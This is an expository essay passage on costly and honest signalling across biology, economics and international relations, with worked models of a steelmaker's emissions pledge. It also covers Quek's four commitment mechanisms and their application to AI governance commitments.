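Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misread his own model. They say Zahavi had proposed two separate ideas. One was that signals are reliable because they are wasteful. The other, from 1977, was that males adjust their display to their condition, because the same display is more costly for a weak male. Grafen's model supports the second idea, which does not involve waste, because each male displays only as much as is worthwhile for him. Penn and Számadó consider the model virtually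 identical to Spence's, although Grafen had written that biologists and economists had little to learn from each other's versions.

In a model of animal contests that Magnus Enquist published in 1985, honest signals have no cost. Two animals want the same food, and each can give one of two cost-free signals, meaning roughly "strong" and "weak". A weak animal that gave the strong signal would scare off other weak ones, but would sometimes have to fight a strong one. If the likely injuries outweigh the extra food, weak animals do best to signal that they are weak. These signals are not cheap talk in the sense used here, because a false one exposes the sender to a penalty, but an observer who measured only the cost of honest signals would find none.

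Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the point for a wide class of models. One of their cases is a chick begging its parent for food. Let z be the amount the chick obtains, ẑ the amount the parent would choose to give if it knew the chick's condition, and B(z) the benefit to the chick. The chick would like more than ẑ, so begging must have some further effect on its fitness, T, that makes exaggeration a bad bargain. Near ẑ, this effect has to take the form

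T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)², where ε is greater than 0.

Here B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit. Adding T to B leaves, near ẑ,

B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)².

This is largest when z equals ẑ, so the chick does best by asking for the amount the parent would want to give. The terms containing (z − ẑ) are the cost of departing from an honest request. D is the cost or benefit of begging to an honest chick, and it doesn't affect which request is best. It can be negative, zero or positive, so reliable begging may be costly, cost-free or beneficial to the chick. The same holds in models like Grafen's, where survival and mating success are multiplied. Grafen concluded that signals must be costly because he also assumed that the worst males bear no cost and that costs rise with the size of the display. Under these assumptions, every male above the worst must bear some cost.

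Critics of the handicap principle prefer to speak of trade-offs between what a sender gives up for a stronger signal and what it gains. The wording matters because senders can differ in either. A hungry chick may beg harder than a well-fed one because food is worth more to it, even if both give up the same amount by begging. Likewise, the committed steelmakers pay as much for a furnace as an indifferent firm with the same plant, but gain more from delivering.

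An experiment with people supports the theory. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) had participants play a signalling game and varied both the cost of honest signals and the trade-offs facing different players. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) report in *A general signalling theory* that honest signalling appeared whenever high-quality and low-quality players faced suitably different trade-offs, whether an honest signal cost the player something, cost nothing or brought an immediate benefit.

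The evidence from animals is harder to interpret. Critics point out that peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones, which seems to conflict with the idea that the train is a burden. But this is consistent with Grafen's model, because stronger males grow longer trains and might fly even better without them. Similarly, a healthy firm with an expensive climate programme may be more profitable than its rivals even if the programme loses money. To measure a signal's cost, researchers have to compare the sender with how it would have fared without the signal, not with other senders.

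Part of the dispute is about words. Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, agrees that Zahavi used "handicap" for several distinct ideas, some of them incompatible with Darwinian logic. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) hold that handicaps and effectively cost-free signals arise from the same general theory, and differ in what the traits were like before animals used them as signals. Neither side now needs to say that waste makes a signal reliable. The critics' main result is the useful one for someone judging a pledge, because it shows that what the sender gives up does not measure how hard the pledge would be to fake.

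Trade-offs can also disappear when a sender has little future to lose. Számadó, Zachar and Penn predict that animals unlikely to survive will therefore invest more in sexual display, and many studies, though not all, have found this. Similarly, a steelmaker close to bankruptcy can sign a loan contract with a heavy penalty for missing a target in ten years' time, because it does not expect to be around to pay.

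### Honest without being sincere

Biologists call a signal "honest" if it is reliable. Grafen called a signal reliable if females could use it to determine a male's true quality, and honest if females judged that quality correctly. The 2023 proof uses "honest" in the same way and adds that a male need not consciously know his own quality. A peacock's tail expresses no belief or intention, so Searle's condition for sincerity does not apply to it. Likewise, an edible butterfly with the wing pattern of a poisonous species sends a dishonest signal to birds without intending anything.

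The word "honest" can mislead people when it is applied to human senders. Someone who reads that costly signals are honest may take a costly pledge as proof that the firm is sincere about its motives. In the example where the reward is 10 and committed firms value the cut at 1, every pledge is honest in the biologists' sense because it correctly identifies a clean firm, but half of the pledges come from indifferent firms, whatever their managers say about their motives.

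## How one action mixes several motives

The steelmakers in the earlier example could only pledge or stay silent, but a real firm also decides how far to cut its emissions. The size of the cut depends on what the firm would have done with nobody watching, how cheaply it can cut more, what it is paid to cut, and how much it wants to be admired. An observer sees only the total cut. Economists have worked out how much an observer can infer about each cause from such a total, and their models suggest that the observer learns least about a sender's own inclinations when the sender has most to gain from making an impression.

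### Natural action and gaming ability

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model senders who differ in two hidden traits. A sender's natural action is what it would do if it had nothing to gain from impressing anyone. Its gaming ability is how easily it can go beyond its natural action. In credit scoring, one of their applications, a borrower may have a good score because she is careful with money or because she knows which accounts to open and close. For a steelmaker, the natural action is the cut it would make if no one were watching, and gaming ability depends largely on what further cuts would cost.

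If every firm had the same gaming ability, each would add the same amount to its natural cut, and a bank could subtract that amount. When firms differ, a large cut may come from a firm that would have made most of it anyway or from one that can easily add to it. Frankel and Kartik call this muddling. They find that as the stakes rise, actions become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural action.

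A version with simple costs shows why. Let n be a firm's natural cut, g its gaming ability and a the cut it makes. The bank wants to know n but sees only a, so it estimates n as c + b·a, where c is a constant. The number b is the weight the bank puts on the action. If b is 0.5, each extra unit of cuts raises the bank's estimate of the natural cut by half a unit. Let s be the stakes, meaning what it is worth to the firm to raise that estimate by one unit. The firm chooses a to maximise

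s(c + b·a) − (a − n)²/(2g).

Another unit of cuts brings the firm s·b and costs it (a − n)/g. It stops where the two are equal, which gives

a = n + s·b·g.

The bank's best weight is the covariance of n and a divided by the variance of a. Suppose n and g are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The covariance is then 1 and the variance of a is 1 + s²b², so

b = 1/(1 + s²b²), or s²b³ + b = 1.

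The weight appears on both sides because it affects how much firms add to their cuts, which in turn affects how much weight the bank should give those cuts. The table shows the solution at several stakes, along with the share of the variation in each trait that the bank can explain from the cuts it sees.

| Stakes (s) | Weight (b) | Extra cut per unit of gaming ability (s·b) | Natural action explained | Gaming ability explained |
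|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 20% | 80% |

At stakes of 2, a firm with a natural cut of 3 and a gaming ability of 1 cuts its emissions by 4 units, and so does a firm with a natural cut of 1 and a gaming ability of 3. The bank has to give them the same estimate. Its estimates are right on average because the constant c allows for the typical firm's extra effort, but it cannot tell which firms make more or less extra effort than that. As the stakes rise, the bank puts less weight on each unit of cuts, but firms still add more cuts because the stakes multiplied by that weight, s·b, keeps growing.

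The figures hold only if costs are quadratic, gaming ability is positive, and the bank knows the stakes, which must be the same for every firm. The bank must also use a linear estimate, which is the best it can do only for certain distributions of the two traits.

The assumption that the traits are uncorrelated matters most. Firms with modern plants may both cut more when unobserved and find further cuts cheap, so the two traits would be positively correlated. At stakes of 2, a correlation of 0.5 leaves the weight at 0.5 but raises the share of natural action explained from 50% to 75%. A correlation of −0.5 lowers that share to 25%.

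The equation agrees closely with an illustration in Frankel and Kartik's follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). Their model has the same form, except that a parameter for how easily senders can manipulate the action replaces the stakes. They imagine an equilibrium weight of 0.7 and suggest that an observer who could commit to a weight in advance might do best with 0.6. Senders would then exaggerate less, so the weight that best fits the new data would be about 0.75. Setting s to about 0.94 makes the equilibrium weight 0.7, and the formulas above then give 0.61 and 0.76 for the other two weights.

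In the illustration, the bank can also reduce its error by committing to a smaller weight. At stakes of 1, committing to 0.59 instead of 0.68 lowers its average squared error from 0.318 to 0.289. The bank has to keep to the smaller weight even though the improved data would justify a larger one, because firms that expected it to raise the weight would go back to exaggerating. A bank with many competitors may be unable to do this, since a rival that used the data fully would make better loans.

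### More observers, less information

Frankel and Kartik show that when more people watch a firm, those already watching it can learn less about it. Suppose that only the bank follows the steelmaker's emissions and the stakes are 1. A newspaper then starts to publish the figures, customers begin to choose suppliers by them, and the stakes rise to 2. The customers learn something from the figures, but the bank, which sees the same figures as before, can now explain only 50% of the variation in natural cuts, down from 68%.

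In the follow-up paper, Frankel and Kartik assume that the extra effort is pure gaming, with no value to the observer. This assumption fits a website that pays for tricks to improve its search ranking. A steelmaker's extra cuts are real, so the newspaper's readers may welcome the higher stakes even though they make the firm's goals harder to infer.

A firm's natural action, which is what it would do without an audience, does not reveal its final goals either. Cheap renewable power could lead a steelmaker that is indifferent to emissions to cut them even when unobserved, and high costs could stop a committed one. Gaming ability also combines different things. In the web-search example, Frankel and Kartik let it include both how willing a website's owners are to manipulate their ranking and what manipulation costs them. Separating natural action from gaming ability would tell the bank what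 the firm would do unobserved, which is useful for forecasting, but the bank would still have to ask why the firm would do it.

### How a reward can spoil a good deed

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, start from the motives themselves. A person who gives blood may value doing so, may want whatever the clinic offers in return, and may want to look generous. They call these motives intrinsic, extrinsic and reputational. Let v be the value a donor places on giving, w the value she places on money, y the payment for each unit she gives, and r what another unit would add to her reputation. She gives until

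marginal cost = v + w·y + r.

In the basic model everyone cares equally about reputation, so an observer who knows the costs and the payment can work out v + w·y from how much someone gives. Without a payment, the second term is zero and the donation reveals v exactly. With a payment, the observer cannot separate the two terms, and a large donation might come from a generous person or from someone who likes money. If v and w are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the observer should attribute only a fraction 1/(1 + y²) of a donor's departure from the average to v. That fraction is a half at a payment of 1 and a fifth at a payment of 2.

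The payment therefore gives people a reason to donate and also takes one away, because donating no longer does as much for their reputation. Suppose that each extra unit costs a donor more than the last, so that the marginal cost equals the amount she has given. Let the average v be 4, the average w be 1, and the reputational motive be worth 4 when a donation reveals v exactly and proportionally less when it reveals less. Leaving aside any wish to avoid looking greedy, the average donation is

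4 + y + 4/(1 + y²).

| Payment (y) | Weight on intrinsic motive | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 8.2 |

With these figures, any payment between about 0.27 and 3.73 brings in less blood than no payment. A payment of 4 brings in slightly more, but observers can then tell almost nothing about who is generous from who donates. People who disliked looking greedy would have another reason not to donate. Bénabou and Tirole show that when observers know much less about people's desire for money than about their interest in the cause, even a slight dislike of looking greedy can make donations fall sharply as soon as a small payment is introduced.

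Fines work the same way as payments. If the government fines steelmakers for missing an emissions target, a firm that would have met the target anyway can no longer show that it would have by meeting it.

Publicity has a similar drawback. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, when people differ in how much they care about their image, making good deeds more visible strengthens the reputational motive but also makes observers suspect that the deeds are for show. This resembles the result about additional observers, except that the desire to be admired takes the place of gaming ability. The same suspicion leads some people to accept payment for a good deed. Refusing the money should restore the deed's meaning, but the refusal would look like an attempt to impress.

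The model also applies to how people judge themselves. Someone may forget why she gave blood ten years ago but remember that she did, and conclude that she is generous. If the clinic had paid her, she could be less sure, as a stranger would be, because she might have done it for the money.

Some of the evidence fits the model well. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Some could earn about $7 by joining, and others could choose to give the money to a cancer charity.

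| Share who agreed to join | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% | 28% |
| Payment of about $7 | 30% | 37% |
| Payment that they could give to charity | 53% | 33% |

Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more than men about being seen, and seeing themselves, as compassionate. If so, their model predicts that women would donate more without a payment and be more likely to respond badly to one. It also explains why the option of giving the money away mattered more to the women. But the argument depends on a difference in image concern that the experiment did not measure, and the 238 participants were split into six groups of only about 40. The increase among the men was not statistically significant.

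Evidence from Switzerland shows the reputational motive more directly. Postal voting made it easier to vote, but neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. In a 2005 study that Bénabou and Tirole cite, Patricia Funk found that overall turnout did not rise and that in small communities it fell. Because effort and visibility fell together, it is hard to say how large either effect was.

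However, Bénabou and Tirole point to ample evidence that payments work, especially in ordinary jobs, where few people expect their colleagues to admire them for coming to work. In the example, a payment always makes donations worse evidence of generosity, whether it raises or lowers the amount people give.

### Two traits, two signals

An observer who is uncertain about two traits needs more than one measurement. Rasmusen illustrates this with a 1989 model by Grinblatt and Hwang in which an entrepreneur sells shares in her company. She can show confidence in its value by keeping a large stake, because this exposes her to risk she would otherwise pass on to investors. A given stake exposes her to more risk if the company is riskier, so a small stake in a risky company can show as much confidence as a large stake in a safe one. Investors who see her keep 10% cannot tell whether the company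 is valuable and risky or less valuable and safe.

The second signal is the price at which she offers the shares. In Rasmusen's figures, an entrepreneur whose shares are worth 120 could keep 40% and offer the rest at 90, or keep 10% and offer the rest at 80. If she kept 10% and asked for 90, investors would conclude that the shares were worth less than 120 and that the risk was low. They can infer the value and the risk only from the stake and the price together.

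The same approach could help with the steelmaker. Suppose its main plant is in the news, so the firm's cut there is n + 2g, while few outsiders follow a second plant, where the cut is n + g. If the cuts are 30 and 20 units, then g is 10 and n is 10. This works because gaming ability affects the cuts at the two plants differently. A measure equal to 2n + 4g would always be twice the first, so it would add no information.

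The calculation assumes that both traits are the same at the two plants and that no accident affects either figure. It also works best before the firm finds out about it, because once the bank announces that it is watching the second plant, the stakes there rise and the two measures become more alike. Two measures could not separate the three motives in the blood-donation model if people differed in all of them.

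### Which actions reveal a motive

An action reveals a motive when people without that motive would rather do something else. One way to arrange this is to offer a reward that only people with the motive want. In another of Rasmusen's examples, applying for a doctorate in economics costs every student the same, but a student who hates economics has no reason to apply because the reward is more economics. The application is therefore good evidence of interest, though it would be weaker evidence if the degree led straight to a large salary in banking.

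Another way to tell the motives apart is to remove the rewards, which may be why people admire anonymous donors so much. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which anonymous gifts were typically less than 1% of all donations, although people widely considered them the most admirable kind. But a gift can't improve anyone's opinion of a donor whose name stays secret, and if the name comes out, observers have to consider whether the donor expected that.

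People may also reveal something by how they decide. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) set out to explain why people care what others think and not only what they do. Suppose someone asks two friends for help with moving house. One says yes at once, and the other asks how many boxes there are. Both turn up and carry the same number of boxes, but many people would trust the first friend more. Only a friend whose help depends on how much work is involved needs to know the number of boxes before agreeing.

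*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which participants could pay to cooperate. In one, participants chose whether to find out the exact cost first. In the other, the researchers recorded how long participants took to decide. Participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Those who did so were more trustworthy than people who cooperated after calculating, and observers trusted them more.

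In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the cost-checking experiment with about 1,300 people in the deciding role. Each decider had 10 pence and read about a player whose partner had cheated her. Deciders could give her 15 pence by paying a price they knew only to be between nothing and 10 pence. They could check the exact price, which was always 5 pence, before choosing whether to help. An observer with another 10 pence then chose how much to entrust to the decider. The experimenters tripled that sum, and the decider chose what share to return. In one condition the observer could take into account whether the decider had checked the price, while in the other this was hidden.

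The share of deciders who checked the price was 78% when checking was hidden and 69% when the observer could learn of it. Helpers who had not checked later returned an average of 48.7% of the money, compared with 43.5% for helpers who had, so not checking was a sign of trustworthiness. The sign was weak because the amounts returned within each group had a standard deviation of nearly 20 percentage points, and many helpers who checked returned more than many who did not.

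Observers gave little weight to whether a helper had checked. They entrusted 63.4% of their money to helpers who had not checked and 60.6% to those who had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among observers who understood the instructions very well, the difference was larger (68.3% against 62.7%) and statistically significant.

Engeler and Raihani also let other participants pay to punish the cheat. These participants, too, checked the price less often when observers could find out (54%) than when observers could not (67%). They apparently meant this as a signal, but punishers who had not checked were not significantly more trustworthy than those who had, and observers did not trust them more.

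The original finding is less certain. FORRT's atlas entry on *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* lists one replication, which failed. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) ran it for *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, in which they repeated 26 online experiments and reproduced the results of 54%. They tested one result from each paper and warn that the outcome need not apply to the paper's other results. Together with Engeler and Raihani's results, this suggests that people adjust how they decide when someone is watching, and that helpers who don't check the cost are slightly more trustworthy. It is less clear whether observers reward helpers for not checking.

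### Imitating an uncalculating helper

People who know that others admire uncalculating help can pretend to be uncalculating. In Engeler and Raihani's experiment, 78% of deciders checked the price in private and 69% did under observation, which suggests that some pretended. Of every 100 observed deciders, 31 did not check. If being observed made nobody more likely to check, about 9 of those 31 would have checked in private. The comparison of trustworthiness combined the two conditions, so it does not show whether these 9 were as trustworthy as the rest.

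A selfish person gains from such imitation only if the trust it wins is worth more to her than the average time she spends helping. Suppose that a favour takes one hour nine times out of ten and 20 hours otherwise, an average of 2.9 hours. She would prefer to ask how long each favour will take and help only with the short ones. But if she can win trust only by agreeing without asking, and that trust is worth five hours to her, she gains 2.1 hours on average by agreeing blindly, and can keep doing so for as long as the favours continue. If the long favours took 60 hours instead, the average would be 6.9 hours, and she would ask first. Agreeing blindly would then suggest that a person either values the friend's welfare or expects to gain more than 6.9 hours from the friendship.

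A selfish person can also check the price in secret. The experimenters knew who had looked and could tell observers, but outsiders seldom know whether a company has checked. A steelmaker may declare that it will cut its emissions "whatever it takes" a month after its engineers privately told the board that the cut would be cheap.

People who deliberate before signalling may still be cooperative. In *Intuitive and deliberative processes underlying commitment signaling for cooperative assortment*, Lang, Ružičková and colleagues (2026) report three studies with 2,223 participants, who could pay to signal their commitment to a group. According to a summary by the researchers' own team, LEVYNA, expensive signals separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly when participants had to choose quickly, but did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. With more time, cooperative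 people were more likely to choose cheap signals, and these predicted later behaviour better.

Even when people who help without calculating are trustworthy, they may not care about the cause. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people first decide whether to contribute to a shared project and then whether to repay a partner's trust. Patient people are more likely to do both because they give more weight to later rewards. Others can therefore use the contribution to judge whom to trust. The conditions for this to work do not depend on how much the project benefits the group, and the results hold even if the benefit is zero. A person's contribution to a flood defence could therefore be good evidence that she will repay a loan, even if she does not mind whether the town floods.

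## Commitments that bind whatever the goals

A binding commitment changes the sender's later incentives so that keeping the promise is its better option, whatever its goals. If breaking the pledge would cost the steelworks more than keeping it, a family living nearby has less need to worry about the managers' motives. Binding oneself is different from informing others about one's goals, though a single act can do both. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits the political scientist James Fearon with clarifying this distinction, which scholars of international relations had often confused.

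### When a promise is worth keeping

Let v be the value a sender places on keeping its promise, F the penalty for breaking it, p the chance of being caught and made to pay, and G the gain from breaking it. The sender keeps the promise if

v + p·F ≥ G.

Suppose the steelmaker would save 10 by skipping the cut it promised, and its loan contract sets a penalty of 50 for doing so. If the bank has a 10% chance of finding out, the expected penalty is only 5. Only firms that value the cut at 5 or more keep the promise, so an indifferent firm (v = 0) breaks it. If better monitoring raises the chance to 30%, the expected penalty is 15 and even an indifferent firm complies. Compliance then reveals almost nothing about the firm's goals, as with a government fine.

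The decision to sign may still be informative. Suppose customers pay 7 to any firm that signs, whether or not it later delivers. At 10% detection, an indifferent firm signs, breaks the promise and comes out 2 ahead on average. At 30%, breaking the promise would cost 15 on average and keeping it would cost 10, both more than the 7 customers pay, so the firm does not sign. A firm that values the cut at 6 signs and complies in both cases, for a net gain of 3. Better monitoring therefore makes the signature evidence of commitment, though a larger reward could lead the indifferent firm to sign again.

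The condition has to hold when the promise falls due, and the figures may have changed by then. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a penalty that looks large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made much richer and less dependent on others. Leaders and their aims also change. If the expected penalty alone exceeds the steelmaker's gain from breaking its promise, a new owner who cares nothing for the climate makes no difference. But if that gain doubles to 20, an expected penalty of 15 no longer binds a firm that is indifferent to the climate.

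### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government could convince an adversary that it would fight. Leaders sink costs when they spend money at the outset that they cannot recover whatever they do next, for instance to mobilise troops. They tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through, for instance making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning.

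A pure sunk cost can only convey information, because spending the money does not change how attractive fighting is relative to backing down. Tying hands can also convey information, because a government that expected to back down would not want to risk the penalty for doing so. But it also makes backing down worse. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

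Many real signals combine a fixed cost with a change in the actor's incentives. Slantchev (2005) observed in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. When he built both effects into one model, bluffing became possible in equilibrium.

### Quek's four mechanisms

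Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in two ways. Sunk costs are immediate and do not depend on what the sender does later, while tied-hands costs come later and do depend on it. The other two combinations are instalment costs, which come later whatever the sender does, and reducible costs, which are immediate but which the sender can offset by keeping its word.

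| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does it inform? | Does it bind? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once, regardless | Yes, if impostors would not pay | No | Impostors gain enough from being believed to pay too |
| Instalment costs | Later, regardless | Yes, but observers may discount future payments | No | Impostors pay too, or the sender stops paying |
| Tied hands | Later, only if the sender breaks its word | Yes, if impostors would not risk the penalty | Yes, if the expected penalty is large enough | Nobody notices or punishes the breach |
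| Reducible costs | At once, with some or all of it recovered by keeping the promise | Yes, if impostors would not risk losing the money | Yes, if the recoverable sum is large enough | The sum is too small, or the sender can recover it anyway |

Quek's example of instalment costs is a nuclear base that the United States builds in an ally's territory. The construction cost is sunk, and the running cost is paid in instalments. Some instalments are unavoidable, perhaps because dismantling the base would cost more than maintaining it. If the sender could stop paying, it may need to tie its hands to make the instalments believable.

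Bomb shelters are an example of a reducible cost. They are expensive, but they reduce a country's losses if it goes to war, so a government that has built them has less reason to back down. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that he was evacuating the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Quek counts the evacuation as a reducible cost because it reduced what the United States stood to lose in a war without making victory more likely.

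The steelmaker's electric furnace works the same way. Suppose the furnace accounts for 7 of the 10 units that the cut would cost. Once the firm has bought it, finishing the cut costs only 3 more, so the gain from breaking the promise falls from 10 to 3. The expected penalty of 5, which was too small before, is now enough to make an indifferent firm comply. But if the firm can resell the furnace at full price, that gain returns to 10.

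Patell and Guest argue that sunk and instalment costs are poorly suited to reassuring another party that one's goals are compatible with its own. A state about to gain overwhelming power wants to avoid a preemptive attack, whatever it plans to do with that power. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 20 to a state that would leave its rivals alone and 50 to one that means to dominate them. Both would accept a sunk cost of 15, but only the aggressive state would accept one of 30, so raising the cost deters the peaceful state first. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and forfeit if it broke its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than an aggressive government expected to gain from domination, which might be enormous.

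### What observers believe

Quek tested how people respond to the four mechanisms in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The signal's cost to Country X was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The participant then rated how likely Country X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

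| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0. Quek reads this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal suggests a lack of resolve. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0 for sunk costs and tied hands, but the difference was not statistically significant for instalment costs. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both levels.

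The advantage of reducible costs partly reflects their low starting point. At a cost of 10, they scored almost the same as tied hands. Average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four zero-cost conditions, so the wording of the scenarios evidently mattered. Participants also judged an invented threat whose costs were given as numbers, whereas real observers have to work out the costs themselves.

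Politicians seem to respond to costly signals much as the public does. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected their assessments of resolve. But a signal can distinguish resolved senders from others without persuading their opponents. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, he randomly gave some players high resolve. These players were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents were no more likely to give way when they did.

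### The dispute over audience costs

Tied hands depend on someone to impose the penalty. In the literature on international crises, this is usually the public at home, and audience costs are the penalties it imposes on leaders who make a threat and then back down. Fearon introduced the idea in a 1994 article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In his model, two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience costs of backing down grow as the confrontation continues. Escalating therefore reveals how willing a leader is to fight. It can also bind a leader who was not willing at first, once backing down has become worse for that leader than war.

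In 2007 Michael Tomz tested the idea by asking survey respondents about hypothetical presidents. Respondents disapproved of presidents who failed to carry out threats, even when Tomz accounted for their views on the policy, and they cited inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubted that this happens outside surveys, where news coverage may not make the broken threat so obvious. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so their disapproval need not reflect concern for the country's reputation abroad.

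Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When leaders did suffer for backing down, the public had usually wanted a hard line before the threat was made. Leaders also left themselves loopholes, as when the Eisenhower administration promised to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and reported "little evidence" that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them (quoted in Quek).

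Defenders of the theory reply that historical cases understate the effect, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid making empty threats. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, found a tension in Trachtenberg's argument, which held both that leaders avoid clear commitments because they do not want to be constrained and that opponents ignore such commitments when leaders make them. Slantchev asked why an opponent would ignore a public threat that really constrains the leader. He also pointed to the Moroccan crisis of 1911, a case in Trachtenberg's own evidence, in which the German government stirred up nationalist feeling and then suffered heavy political damage for retreating. Snyder and Borghard would presumably ask whether the public was angry about the broken threat or about the retreat itself.

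The critics have the better evidence on how often leaders use audience costs to bind themselves, but Slantchev is right that leaders' reluctance to do so suggests the costs are real. Most of this evidence concerns threats, and promises of restraint may work differently. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States appeared to benefit.

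The debate suggests asking whether the steelmaker's pledge adds to the penalty for failing to cut emissions. Customers who care about emissions might leave a firm that fails to cut them, whether or not it had promised to. In that case, the risk of losing customers gives the firm a reason to make the cut, but the pledge does not bind it any further.

### The four mechanisms applied to AI

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied Quek's classification to artificial intelligence. Its case studies covered military AI, the American government's promotion of AI that respects democratic values, and companies' releases of language models, including Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. The report gives these examples:

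- **Tying hands:** public policy statements, votes in international bodies and promises to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs:** licensing requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres.
- **Reducible costs:** investments in models whose workings people can interpret, and commitments to help develop investment standards.

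CSET defines costly signals as those for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This fits tied hands but not sunk or instalment costs, which the sender pays even if it keeps its word. The listed examples are also harder to classify than they appear. A testing facility lowers the cost of keeping a promise to test models, so the facility's cost is partly reducible, like that of the electric furnace. Accounting for chips costs money every year, but it may mainly raise the chance that someone detects a breach of another promise. A company that breaks its safety promises may still recover its spending on interpretable models by selling better products, in which case the spending does not bind it.

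CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently than governments do. An observer therefore has to estimate how large a penalty would seem to the sender.

### Who can change the terms

A sender that wants to escape a promise may not need to break it. If the steelmaker's directors set the target themselves, they may be able to replace it with a weaker one. Let A be what it would cost them to do so, in embarrassment or lost business. The firm now keeps the original promise only if

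v + (the smaller of p·F and A) ≥ G.

With a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 15 and the gain from breaking the promise is 10, so a firm that places no value on the cut would comply. But if the directors can amend the target at a cost of 2, the firm can save 10 without risking the penalty. Even a firm that values the cut at 6 would amend the target, because it would still gain 2. Raising the penalty to 500 wouldn't change that decision, because the penalty doesn't apply once the target is amended.

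Governments often write agreements with terms that let them avoid their commitments. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) argues that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being drawn into the wrong war. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets its members judge whether they have to fight, and that, given this language, no member has clearly violated one. Compliance with such treaties is therefore weak evidence that they bind anyone. AI companies can likewise amend the safety frameworks they write for themselves, and several have done so.

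Some actions are harder to reverse than a document. If the steelmaker demolished its coal-fired furnaces, it would have to build new ones to return to its old methods. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes breaking a promise extremely difficult or impossible. One of their examples is building AI systems that cannot or will not help to threaten other countries. They note that developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and that rivals would also need to know that no secret systems existed without the same limits.

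A promise is also harder to amend when someone else controls its terms. A loan contract does this if the firm needs the bank's consent to change the target, though a bank that wants to keep the firm's business may consent readily. Suppose the bank would refuse, and customers pay 7 only for pledges that need its consent. The firm that values the cut at 6 still gains 3 by signing. An indifferent firm would lose 3, although it would gladly have signed a pledge it could rewrite.

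## Environmental commitments by firms

Companies have made environmental promises for long enough that researchers can compare the promises with the pollution that followed. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, and many large companies now publish their greenhouse gas emissions. A firm that doesn't care about the environment can still gain from a costly commitment, for example by forestalling a stricter law, raising its rivals' costs, distracting attention from its worse activities, or winning praise for a target that few people will check.

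### Forestalling stricter law

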